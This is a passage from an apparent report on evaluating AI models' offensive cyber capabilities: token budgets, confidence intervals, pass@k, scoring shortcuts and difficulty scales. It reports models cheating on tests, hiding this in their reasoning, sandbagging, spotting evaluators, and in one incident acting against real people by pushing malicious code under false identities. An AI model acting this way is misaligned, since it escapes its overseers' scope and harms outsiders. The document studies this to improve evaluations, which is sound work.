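Once a task or range is ready, the evaluator decides how long the model may work on it, with what tools, under which restrictions and how many times. These settings can change a score as much as replacing the model with its successor. After the runs, someone has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, because a model can capture a flag without carrying out the intended attack or miss one for reasons unrelated to skill.

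### Token budgets

When AISI ran seven models on its first two ranges with different token budgets, performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used, so each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau. These gains require no technical skill, only the money for the tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens. A 59% gain would bring that to 15.6, and AISI later reported an average of 16 for this model. The tenfold budget therefore added about six steps, or slightly less than two per doubling.

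Larger budgets also help recent models on shorter tasks. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular each ran part of their private suites with unusually high limits of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Earlier models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so evaluators had little reason to run them for longer.

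A model's success rate can't be interpreted without knowing the token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is about 4.6 doublings of the smaller, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the trend continued, the model would reach 35% with 100 million tokens and 41% with 200 million. Two evaluators could test this model on the same tasks and correctly report 5% and 41%. If a developer's policy required stronger safeguards at 20%, whether the model needed them would depend on the budget.

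A low token budget hurts performance most on long tasks. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens a model needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and a one-hour task took millions. No model had completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. Ten attempts with 10 million tokens each would have used as many tokens as one attempt with 100 million, but none would have finished.

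The token budget also affects estimates of progress over time. AISI estimates the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the leading models of mid-2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. A developer that tests every model with the same small budget can therefore underestimate both the newest model's ability and how fast models are improving.

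*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a token budget was large enough by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it. The difference is then converted into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. For example, a model that solves 57% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 60% with 50 million gains 3 points from the doubling. Dividing 3 by log₁₀(2), or 0.301, gives about 10 points per tenfold increase. The paper treats a gain below 1 point per tenfold increase as weak remaining growth.

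All ten models examined on AISI's CTF tasks were still above that line at 50 million tokens, and so were three of the five on The Last Ones at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, and the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview probably because it was already completing most of the steps. A buyer should ask for the score at half the token budget, which the evaluator can usually calculate from the same runs.

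In notes on measuring model ability, METR (2026) considers a raw score good enough if the evaluator spent a reasonable amount and spending more would hardly change the score. If spending more would raise the score substantially, the measure has to take spending into account.

Irregular does this with cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Irregular's *Publications* explains that an attacker could still profit from a low success rate by trying repeatedly, so a low rate can look more reassuring than it should. Suppose an attempt costs $0.50 with the small budget in AISI's example and $10 with the large one. The first figure is invented, but the second matches the average cost of AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens. A success then costs $10 with the small budget and $33 with the large one, even though the large budget's success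 rate is six times as high.

An attacker with many easy targets might therefore prefer short attempts. But short attempts would never break a target that takes 30 million tokens, however many the attacker made. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success on difficult tasks first falls as the budget grows, then rises when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. Evaluators should calculate cost per success separately for easy and hard tasks, because a combined figure can hide the tasks that only long runs solve.

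### Scaffold, safeguards and model version

Long runs depend on the scaffold as well as the model. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the transcript gets too long, AISI's scaffold replaces older parts with a summary. A scaffold without this function might end the run early or leave the model without its earlier findings. AISI could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, though models of different ages gained different amounts from extra tokens in the same type of scaffold.

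The scaffold also determines what feedback the model gets. In AISI's cyber tests, the model is told whether it has completed the task. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of such feedback on a set of expert-level academic questions, but not on cyber tasks. Letting models submit repeated answers raised their success rate by 25.2 percentage points if they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points if they weren't. An attacker usually finds out from the target whether an exploit worked, so this feedback is realistic for exploits. It is less realistic for industrial espionage, where nobody tells the spy whether a copied file contains the right designs.

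Readers need to know many settings to interpret a developer's own tests. In *GLM-5.3*, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI states that it tested its model on ExploitBench in Claude Code, at the highest reasoning setting, without web tools and with at most 300 rounds of interaction. For each flaw, it pooled the model's achievements across three test runs, so the model could get credit for a combination of steps that it never completed in a single attempt. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure how many of the steps a model can complete, but it overstates how far the model would get in one attempt.

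Safeguards can lower a score. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they may add classifiers, separate filters that block such requests or the answers to them. A report has to state which safeguards were active. A customer may find ways around them, so a low score with safeguards on is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do unless someone has also tested how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

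A model may change between the test and the release. After the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's early ranges, AISI noted that estimates of a model's ability can change noticeably when a later version is tested. A buyer should ask exactly which checkpoint was tested and when. If the developer kept training the model after the test, the evaluator should repeat at least the hardest tasks.

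### What ten attempts can show

Even with fixed settings, a model may succeed in one run and fail in the next. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the observed result. For a success rate *p* in *n* attempts, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, this gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%.

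| Result | 95% interval | Model and range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 2–40% | Kimi K3, The Last Ones |
| 2 of 10 | 6–51% | GPT-5.5, The Last Ones, first report |
| 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Claude Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones |
| 6 of 10 | 31–83% | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones |
| 12 of 12 | 76–100% | GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy |

The intervals for GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview overlap, so the models can't be ranked, but the overlap doesn't show that they are equal. If one model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, another would need to succeed in 9 of 10 for Fisher's exact test to put the probability of such a gap arising by chance below 5%. With 8 successes, the probability is 7%. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60% requires about 42 attempts per model.

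The interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts lies entirely above the one for 3 in 10, but the two results come from different networks. The newer model is probably stronger, because it succeeded more often on a network that AISI built to be harder. That conclusion depends on a judgement about the networks' relative difficulty, which the intervals don't measure.

Comparisons within Zero Energy are safer. Both Astra models clearly did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and two failures by GPT-5.6 Sol would have been enough to show this. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been as good as GPT-6.2 Astra and two of the 14 runs had failed, the chance that both failures were GPT-5.6 Sol's would be 1 in 91.

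A suite with many tasks provides more data, but repeated attempts at the same task add less information than attempts at new ones. The CTF tests analysed by McFadyen and colleagues consist of 71 tasks with five attempts each, or 355 runs per model. If a model succeeded in 60% of the runs and they were all independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way. But a model that solves a task once is likely to solve it again. In the extreme case, where it solves each task either always or never, the repeats add no information about other tasks of the same kind, and the margin is about 11 points. Evaluators who want to know how a model would do on new tasks should therefore spend money on more tasks before adding many repeats.

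Graphs of performance against budget can also hide small samples. In its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI had fewer runs per model beyond 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, and it marked that point on its graph. Estimates beyond that point are less certain, although they are the most relevant to a well-funded attacker.

Evaluators can save money by deciding during the test where more runs are needed. AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. Evaluators have to set the stopping rule before the runs begin, because stopping as soon as the model succeeds, or as soon as the result looks reassuring, will give a biased success rate.

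### Average success and success at least once

Average success is the share of all attempts that succeed. Evaluators also report pass@k, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks the model solved at least once in *k* attempts. AISI has used pass@k as its main statistic in pre-release tests.

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose two models each succeed in half of their attempts on a suite, with five attempts per task. Model A solves the same half of the tasks every time, so its pass@5 is 50%. Model B has a 50% chance on every task, so its expected pass@5 is 97%. If the first failure would alert the target, model B loses this advantage, and an attacker would do better to use model A on the tasks it can solve.

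A single lucky or invalid success is enough to raise pass@k. McFadyen and colleagues therefore count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of its five attempts succeed. They measure reliability separately, as the share of successful attempts on those tasks. The stricter rule misses many tasks that the model can solve only occasionally. A task that the model solves 10% of the time has only an 8% chance of being counted, compared with 41% if one success were enough. For exploit writing on a private machine, where an attacker can retry indefinitely, it is better to keep single successes and have someone check each one.

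### Prohibited shortcuts

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, examines how often models cheat in AISI's cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules to reach a goal in a way the task was not meant to allow. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target or probed the testing software for the answer.

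According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%. Attempts did not become steadily more or less common as models grew more capable. AISI thinks the details of how developers train a model have a large influence on how often it tries to cheat.

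These rates count attempts, so they don't show how many successes were invalid. A model may try a forbidden route, fail and then solve the task properly. The counts are also minimums. AISI used another AI model as a monitor to search the transcripts, adjusted it to reduce false alarms and tested it against cases that people had found. That test can show how many known cases the monitor misses, but not how many both it and the human reviewers overlook.

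Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit their attempts to cheat, and they described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Reviewers therefore need to check the commands a model ran and the source of any answer it submitted, rather than rely on its explanation.

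AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and it knows of no case in which cheating inflated a published result. It notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Transcript reviews take time, and short testing periods make them harder to complete. A contract should reserve time for reading transcripts after the last run, so that a delay in testing doesn't shorten the review.

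### Recalled code

A model can reach the right answer without using the skill the test was meant to measure, even if it breaks no rule. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* describes a study in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result.

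When an evaluator adds a flaw to an existing program, a model that has memorized the original can look for the flaw by comparing the two versions. The comparison usually wouldn't reveal an ordinary flaw, because the memorized version would contain it too. Success in such a test is therefore a poor guide to how well the model would find real flaws in the same software.

In some of the runs behind the 80% figure, the recalled code gave the model an early clue, while in others it supported a finding the model had already made. The model might therefore have succeeded in some of these runs without its memory. The figure comes from the study's tests of finding flaws, not from its 13 simulated attack scenarios. GLM-5.3 refused none of those scenarios and completed three at least once, which was Irregular's strongest result for a model with public weights.

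Using remembered code was not against the rules of the flaw-finding tests, so the word "cheated" in the headline fits only a separate experiment, in which Irregular explicitly forbade the model to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did it anyway and used the code to reach correct answers.

Recall shows up in a transcript as code or names that appear in none of the files the model has opened. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent it, because the knowledge is already in the model. Evaluators can write new programs for the test, or make many harmless changes to a public one so that comparing it with the original no longer reveals the planted flaw. They can also plant similar flaws in familiar and unfamiliar code and compare the success rates. A much higher rate in familiar code would suggest that much of the model's success depends on already knowing the code.

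### Broken tasks, refusals and deliberate underperformance

A broken task may look like a hard one. The signs of a broken task in transcripts are an error message that is the same for every model, a service that never responds, or a series of runs that all stop at the same point. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that tests of AI agents depend on many pieces of software, and any of them may contain bugs that the pass rate doesn't reveal. The best check is to run a known solution before and after the test. Errors can also make a task easier, as the misconfigured router did in Zero Energy.

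An impossible task can also provoke cheating. Because of a configuration error, AISI gave one model a cyber task that had no solution. The model tried so persistently to get into AISI's testing systems that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage. Someone who saw only the attempted break-in might conclude that the model was unusually prone to cheating. To compare cheating rates fairly, evaluators should leave out such tasks or give them to every model.

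A refusal is easy to recognise when the model writes that it won't continue, but a partial refusal is harder to spot. The model may describe an attack in general terms without running any commands, or do only the harmless parts of the task. If a classifier intervened, the transcript will usually contain a blocked or missing response instead of a refusal written by the model. An evaluator who wants to measure ability should repeat these runs with the safeguards off.

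If that isn't possible, the report should give the success rate both with refusals counted as failures and with refusals left out. Leaving them out, as Liu and colleagues did with 12 of Claude Opus 4.7's trials, assumes that the model would have done as well in those runs as in the others. It may have done worse, because models are more likely to refuse tasks that look dangerous, and those tasks may also be harder.

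A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse than it could because it expects a high score to have consequences. The clearest sign would be a model reasoning about the test and then making an intentional mistake. Weaker signs include dropping a promising approach for no stated reason, submitting an answer that contradicts its own findings, and failing at an easy step after completing harder ones, but each of these can also be an ordinary error. According to AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a few surprising failures are weak evidence of sandbagging.

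A model can sandbag only if it suspects it is being tested, and tests are hard to hide. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its test environments had identified AISI by name, despite countermeasures, and worked out who one of its human operators was. AISI has also tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, where one team prepares underperforming models and another tries to identify them.

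To check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, evaluators can compare runs with and without a mention of a test in the prompt, and offer the model a reason to do well. They can also check whether a little extra training on similar tasks produces a sudden jump in performance, which would suggest that the model already had the skill. These checks can expose sandbagging but can't rule it out, which is another reason to give failures less weight than successes.

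### How to score a run with a shortcut

Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of ten tasks and captures the flag in 20 of its 50 runs. The transcripts show that it used a prohibited shortcut in 6 of those 20 runs. It captured the flag at least once in seven of the tasks, but in two of these only by using the shortcut. The table shows the effect of three ways of scoring the six runs.

| Treatment of the six runs | Average success | Tasks solved at least once |
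|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 of 50, or 40% | 7 of 10 |
| Failure | 14 of 50, or 28% | 5 of 10 |
| Void, removed from the total | 14 of 44, or 32% | 5 of 10 |

How to score a run in which the model took a shortcut depends on the shortcut. If the model found an unplanned flaw in the target itself, as in some of ExploitGym's rejected exploits, the run should count as a success when judging danger. If it found the answer online or took it from the testing software, no real target would offer the same route. Counting the run as a failure then gives a minimum estimate of the model's ability, since the model may also have been able to solve the task properly.

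Treating the runs with cheating as void assumes that the model would otherwise have succeeded in them about as often as in the remaining 44. If models tend to cheat when they are stuck, the true success rate is lower than 32%. If they take a shortcut as soon as they see one, even on tasks they could solve, the rate may be higher.

The best solution is to close the shortcut and repeat the six runs. The result would then be between 14 and 20 successes. If the evaluator can't repeat the runs, the report should give both 28% and 40% and describe the shortcuts. With only one figure, a developer whose threshold was, say, 35% wouldn't see that the result could fall on either side of it.

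The evaluator should also settle these rules before testing begins. After reading the transcripts, Google DeepMind's experts decided to count Gemini 3 Pro's two shortcut solutions. They may well have been right, but a judgement made after the results are known is easier for someone who wants a high or low score to influence.

### Containment and the July incident

A shortcut can also affect people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a comparison of two cyber ranges in which seven models made 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

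AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. The investigation has found no resulting harm.

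AISI had given the agents the internet connection, so they had not broken out of the test environment. AISI attributed their behaviour to several causes, including the difficulty of the task and errors in some prompts that led the agents to believe they could not succeed without exceeding their remit. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. The errors don't fully explain the behaviour, since the agents acted the same way in some runs where they had the necessary instructions. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation while it ran.

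The incident also made the runs dependent on each other, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had created. A confidence interval calculated as if the runs were independent would be too narrow, and a later success might partly reflect an earlier agent's work. Evaluators have to reset the machines between runs and also prevent agents from sharing anything outside the test environment.

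AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute had finished the first phase of its security work and could resume most testing. It had tightened its internet access controls, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. Under the policy set out in the incident report, staff must now justify internet access case by case instead of granting it by default. AISI also committed to more checks that a task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route.

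Buyers need to be able to trace problems that are discovered later. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator who discovers a configuration error after three months could tell a customer which runs it affected. Anthropic had to do this kind of tracing in the summer of 2026, when it searched more than 141,000 runs for cases in which its models had reached outside companies' systems. For every run, the evaluator should keep the transcript, model version, task configuration and network settings, including a record of what the model could actually reach.

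Switching off the internet makes a test safer but less realistic. Human attackers use the internet to look up documentation, download tools and read about newly published flaws. They also use it to study and contact a company's staff, and to control compromised machines through ordinary online services. A model without access has to rely on its memory or build its own tools, so its score may understate what it could do for an attacker. But it also can't search for a published solution, which removes one source of inflated scores.

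Evaluators can restore some of the realism without an open internet connection by providing local copies of software packages and documentation, fixed at a known date, and by simulating websites and employees inside the range. In some of its tests of GLM-5.3, Zhipu AI allowed access only to essential sites for installing basic tools. A list of permitted sites is safer if the model can download from them but can't upload anything. None of these substitutes fully reproduces the changing public internet or the reactions of real people.

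The size of the loss depends on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in all 12 runs without internet access, but reconnaissance of a real company's staff would suffer much more. Evaluators can measure the effect by running the same tasks with and without a local library of tools and documents. They should also rerun some older models under the new conditions, because a drop from AISI's results before October could be due to the missing connection rather than a weaker model.

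## Combining results from several suites

An evaluation produces dozens of numbers, from success rates on single skills to the number of steps completed on a cyber range, but whoever decides whether to release the model usually wants one answer. Evaluators can summarize the results as an average, the hardest task solved, a profile by skill or attack stage, a score weighted by difficulty, or the length of task the model can complete. The choice of summary can make the same model look safer or more dangerous.

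### One model on three suites

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on three suites and ran GPT-5.6 Sol on them for comparison. FrontierCyber contains open-path tasks on real products, CyScenarioBench contains multi-stage operations, and the Atomic Challenges test single skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports the number of scenarios that GPT-5.6 Sol solved.

| Suite | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
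|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | Challenges solved, of 226 | 34 (15%) | 86 (38%) |
| CyScenarioBench | Average success | 27% | 59% |
| CyScenarioBench | Scenarios solved at least once, of 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | Average success | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | Average success | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | Average success | 51% | 52% |

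If the three suites get equal weight, as do the three skills within the Atomic Challenges, GPT-6 Astra scores 60% and GPT-5.6 Sol 40%. Across all suites, GPT-6 Astra solved 115 of 258 tasks at least once, or 45%. FrontierCyber accounts for a third of the weight in the 60% score but almost nine-tenths of the 258 tasks. The 60% score also mixes two measures, because FrontierCyber counts solved challenges while the other figures average over attempts.

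The model got no better at avoiding detection, but neither total reflects this. If its success rate in evasion had halved to 26%, the average over the suites would have dropped by only 3 points. The model succeeded in every attempt at the other two skills, so the two Atomic Challenges (of 22) that it never solved must both have tested evasion. A company with an alert security team might care more about the model's weakness in evasion than about the other results in the table.

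A profile by skill would show the weakness, but it can hide how hard the tasks were. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the Atomic Challenges for finding and exploiting flaws, but 38% on FrontierCyber, which tests much the same skill on real products. A profile that gave only one of these figures would be misleading, so each skill needs a separate entry for each level of difficulty.

Combining two figures from the same suite can also reveal more than either does alone. Dividing a model's average success rate by the share of scenarios it ever solved gives its success rate on those scenarios. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and solved nine of ten scenarios, so it succeeded in about 66% of its attempts at those nine. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 45% of its attempts at the six it solved. GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, therefore handles more kinds of operation and is more reliable at those it can handle.

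None of these success rates accounts for cost. OpenAI reports Irregular's estimate that a success with GPT-6 Astra cost about a third as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

### What averages and weights depend on

An average depends on how many tasks of each kind a suite contains. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, a collection of existing and new benchmarks, includes about 14,500 knowledge questions and 117 standard CTF tasks. In 2025, leading models scored about 70% on the knowledge tests, but only 20–40% in exercises where they had to attack and defend at the same time. If the questions and CTF tasks were pooled, a model that answered 70% of the questions correctly and failed every CTF task would score 69%. Solving all 117 tasks would add less than one point.

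Suites that no longer separate the best models have a similar effect. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview got its own code running for 18 of 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 for none. Averaging the two suites puts Mythos Preview 21 points ahead. Adding three more suites with results like those on AISI's expert tasks would shrink the lead to 7 points.

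Weighting tasks by difficulty seems fairer, but it requires choosing the weights. FrontierCyber groups its challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any of the seven Elite challenges. The next table combines these results in four ways.

| Summary | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
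|---|---|---|
| Share of all challenges solved | 15% | 38% |
| Average of the four bands, equal weights | 11.5% | 33% |
| Average of the four bands, weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 9.5% | 24% |
| Hardest band with at least one success | Hard | Hard |

The last row shows no progress, although the newer model solved two and a half times as many challenges. The hardest success can show that something is possible, but it depends on a single task, which may have been easier than anyone thought. It also doesn't measure improvement within a band.

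Giving Hard challenges a weight of 3 makes sense only if models find them harder than Medium ones, but GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges. Irregular hasn't published the size of either band, but chance could explain the reversal whatever the sizes. Even if the 219 challenges below Elite were split evenly between Medium and Hard, with no Easy ones, a gap this large would appear more than one time in ten between equally difficult bands. So the results don't show that Medium challenges are harder, but they also don't support treating Hard ones as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate hardly varied across the three lower bands, so predicted difficulty was almost no guide to which of those challenges it would solve. Until predicted difficulty matches results better, the share solved in each band is safer to use than a weighted total.

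### Scoring difficulty with SOLVE

Evaluators have more information for judging a task's difficulty when they know the flaw. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes a method for scoring the difficulty of a complete vulnerability and exploit task from 0 to 10. An expert who knows the solution rates the task on a set of factors, and formulas turn the ratings into four component scores and then a total. Irregular wanted to be able to report, for example, that a model reliably solves tasks at level 3, struggles at level 5 and fails at level 7.

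| Component | Factors |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | How readable, complex and long the code is, and how much of it an attacker can reach |
| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaw is, how many kinds of flaw are involved, and how widely they are spread through the software |
| Exploit development | How complicated the exploit is, how many techniques it needs, and how hard it is to deliver to the target |
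| Expert knowledge | How much specialist knowledge the task requires, for instance in cryptography |

The total is a smooth maximum, so it stays close to the score of the hardest component. A task with one very hard part therefore scores high even if the rest is simple. Irregular classes tasks that score below 4 as easy, 4 to 6.9 as medium, 7 to 8.9 as hard, and 9 or above as expert. A newcomer to security research can usually solve an easy task, while a hard one takes an expert.

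SOLVE scores a task together with its conditions, so the same flaw can get different scores. The task with the insulin-pump maker's file-transfer server would score lower if the instructions named the flaw, and higher if the attacker ended up in a restricted account and had to gain further rights.

Irregular checked the method on 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. SOLVE scores explained about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge (on a logarithmic scale) and 72% of the variation in how long the first solve took. Those two competition statistics predicted each other only slightly better, at 88%. This is a good result for a method that doesn't require a competition. But Irregular selected the 16 challenges, and a few of them were clear outliers. The competitors were also people, and Irregular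 acknowledges that difficulty may differ between humans and models.

SOLVE can't score a task that depends on a flaw nobody has found, because the expert scoring it has to know the flaw. It therefore doesn't apply to much of FrontierCyber, where Irregular has to rely on predictions. Experts may also score the same task differently.

#### From tasks to whole operations

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the method to operations with many steps. It keeps vulnerability research and exploit development, and adds reconnaissance, operational security (staying hidden), social engineering (deceiving people to gain access) and planning. Evaluators score the first five separately for each step. If these scores are *c*₁ to *c*₅, the score for the step is

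ln(e^*c*₁ + e^*c*₂ + e^*c*₃ + e^*c*₄ + e^*c*₅ − 4).

Subtracting 4 keeps skills that score zero from adding anything. A step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for staying hidden gets 3.2 overall. A similar formula combines the step scores into a score for the operation, and evaluators then add a fifth of the planning score.

Because of the logarithm, many easy steps can add up to a medium operation. Ten steps of 3.0 each give about 5.3 before planning, the same as a single step of 5.3. But a newcomer could do any of the ten steps, while the single step requires an experienced researcher. Irregular's example, based on the methods of the Russian espionage group APT29, scores 5.4 in total although its hardest step scores only 3.4. Irregular therefore publishes the score for each step alongside the total.

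The scale also makes simple weighted averages misleading. Irregular treats each point as a roughly exponential increase in difficulty. If an evaluator used SOLVE+ scores directly as weights, a level 8 task would count as much as two level 4 tasks, but with exponential weights it would count as much as 55. Neither choice is obviously right, and the choice can greatly change a model's weighted score. Plotting the success rate against the difficulty score avoids the need to choose weights.

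Irregular suggests that the scores can also indicate uplift, since a model that completes an expert-level step gives its user expert-level ability. This is plausible if the model can do the step unattended. But a novice might not know which step to ask for or recognise a wrong answer, so the score can't replace a study with human participants.

### The length of task in human time

AISI's cyber time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes human experts, instead of by expert scores. AISI estimates how a model's success rate on AISI's narrow suite falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which that rate reaches 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

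To measure progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the leading models over time:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *h*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the time in months and *d* is the doubling time. In November 2025, AISI put *d* at 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, the slower trend reaches 45 minutes after a year and the faster one 94 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

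The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model. Leaving any one out gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of between 7.6 and 5.3 times a year. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, which makes it less likely that the pace is peculiar to AISI's suite. The similar pace doesn't show that a model can handle equally long tasks in both fields.

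The current level is much less certain than the past trend. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rarely failed even the six tasks that take eight hours or more. AISI therefore has to extend the curve beyond its tasks to find where success falls to 80%, which makes its estimates very uncertain at the upper end. AISI also has few measured human times for the longest tasks, so a difference between two experts' working speeds would change a model's horizon even if the model stayed the same.

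The 80% standard suits someone who wants to delegate work to a model and rely on the result, but an attacker who can retry in private could use the model for tasks well beyond its horizon. The narrow suite consists of self-contained exercises, so a horizon of 20 hours wouldn't mean the model could complete a range that takes an expert 20 hours.

### Why skill scores don't multiply into chain scores

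A simple way to estimate the chance of a complete attack from the success rates of its parts is to assume that the steps are independent and equally likely to succeed. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the whole attack succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. For 32 steps, the length of AISI's range The Last Ones, a success rate of 95% per step gives 19% for the whole attack, and a rate of 98% gives 52%. A small improvement in single skills can therefore produce a large improvement in complete attacks, and an evaluator who tests only the skills may not anticipate it.

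The formula still predicts range scores poorly because it leaves out retries and alternative routes. If the model may retry each failed step once, with the same chance as before, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the chain 92%. Retries help less on a monitored network. If each failure has a 50% chance of getting the intruder thrown out before the retry, the chain succeeds 43% of the time. Two independent routes with a 19% chance each give the attacker a 35% chance of getting through.

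Steps in a real attack are also rarely independent. A model that understands how a network manages its accounts will probably do well at several steps that depend on this, and one that doesn't may fail them all. If a model completes each of 32 steps 95% of the time, its chance of completing the whole chain could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It is 95% if the same runs would fail every step, and it can fall to 0% if the failures are spread across different runs as much as possible.

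Irregular's results show that multiplying a model's three Atomic averages can be a poor way to predict its CyScenarioBench score. The product was 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 27%, and 52% for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 59%. There was no good reason to expect a match, because the scenarios need the skills behind those averages in varying amounts and also require planning, which the Atomic Challenges don't test.

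Results on The Last Ones suggest that failure isn't equally likely at every step either. If it were, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed 3 of 10 runs, would have averaged about 18 steps instead of 22, and Kimi K3, which completed 1 of 10, would have averaged 12 instead of 17. Both results are what we would expect if most of the difficulty came late, though ten runs per model are too few to be sure. Evaluators should test models on the whole chain directly and use the skill scores to explain where models fail.

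### Figures that can share a scale

Results from different snapshots of the same suite can be incomparable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or 10%. When Irregular later tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra together on a snapshot of 226 challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15%. GPT-6 Astra solved 38%, which is about two and a half times GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the same snapshot but about four times its earlier rate.

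On the Atomic Challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol's average success on exploitation tasks fell from 91% in the earlier assessment to 85% in the later one, so something other than the model's skill probably affected the results. Chance, the number of attempts, the scaffold or changes to the tasks could have caused the difference. The same factors could explain the apparent decline from GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all 22 challenges at least once in the earlier assessment, to GPT-6 Astra, which solved 20 in the later one.

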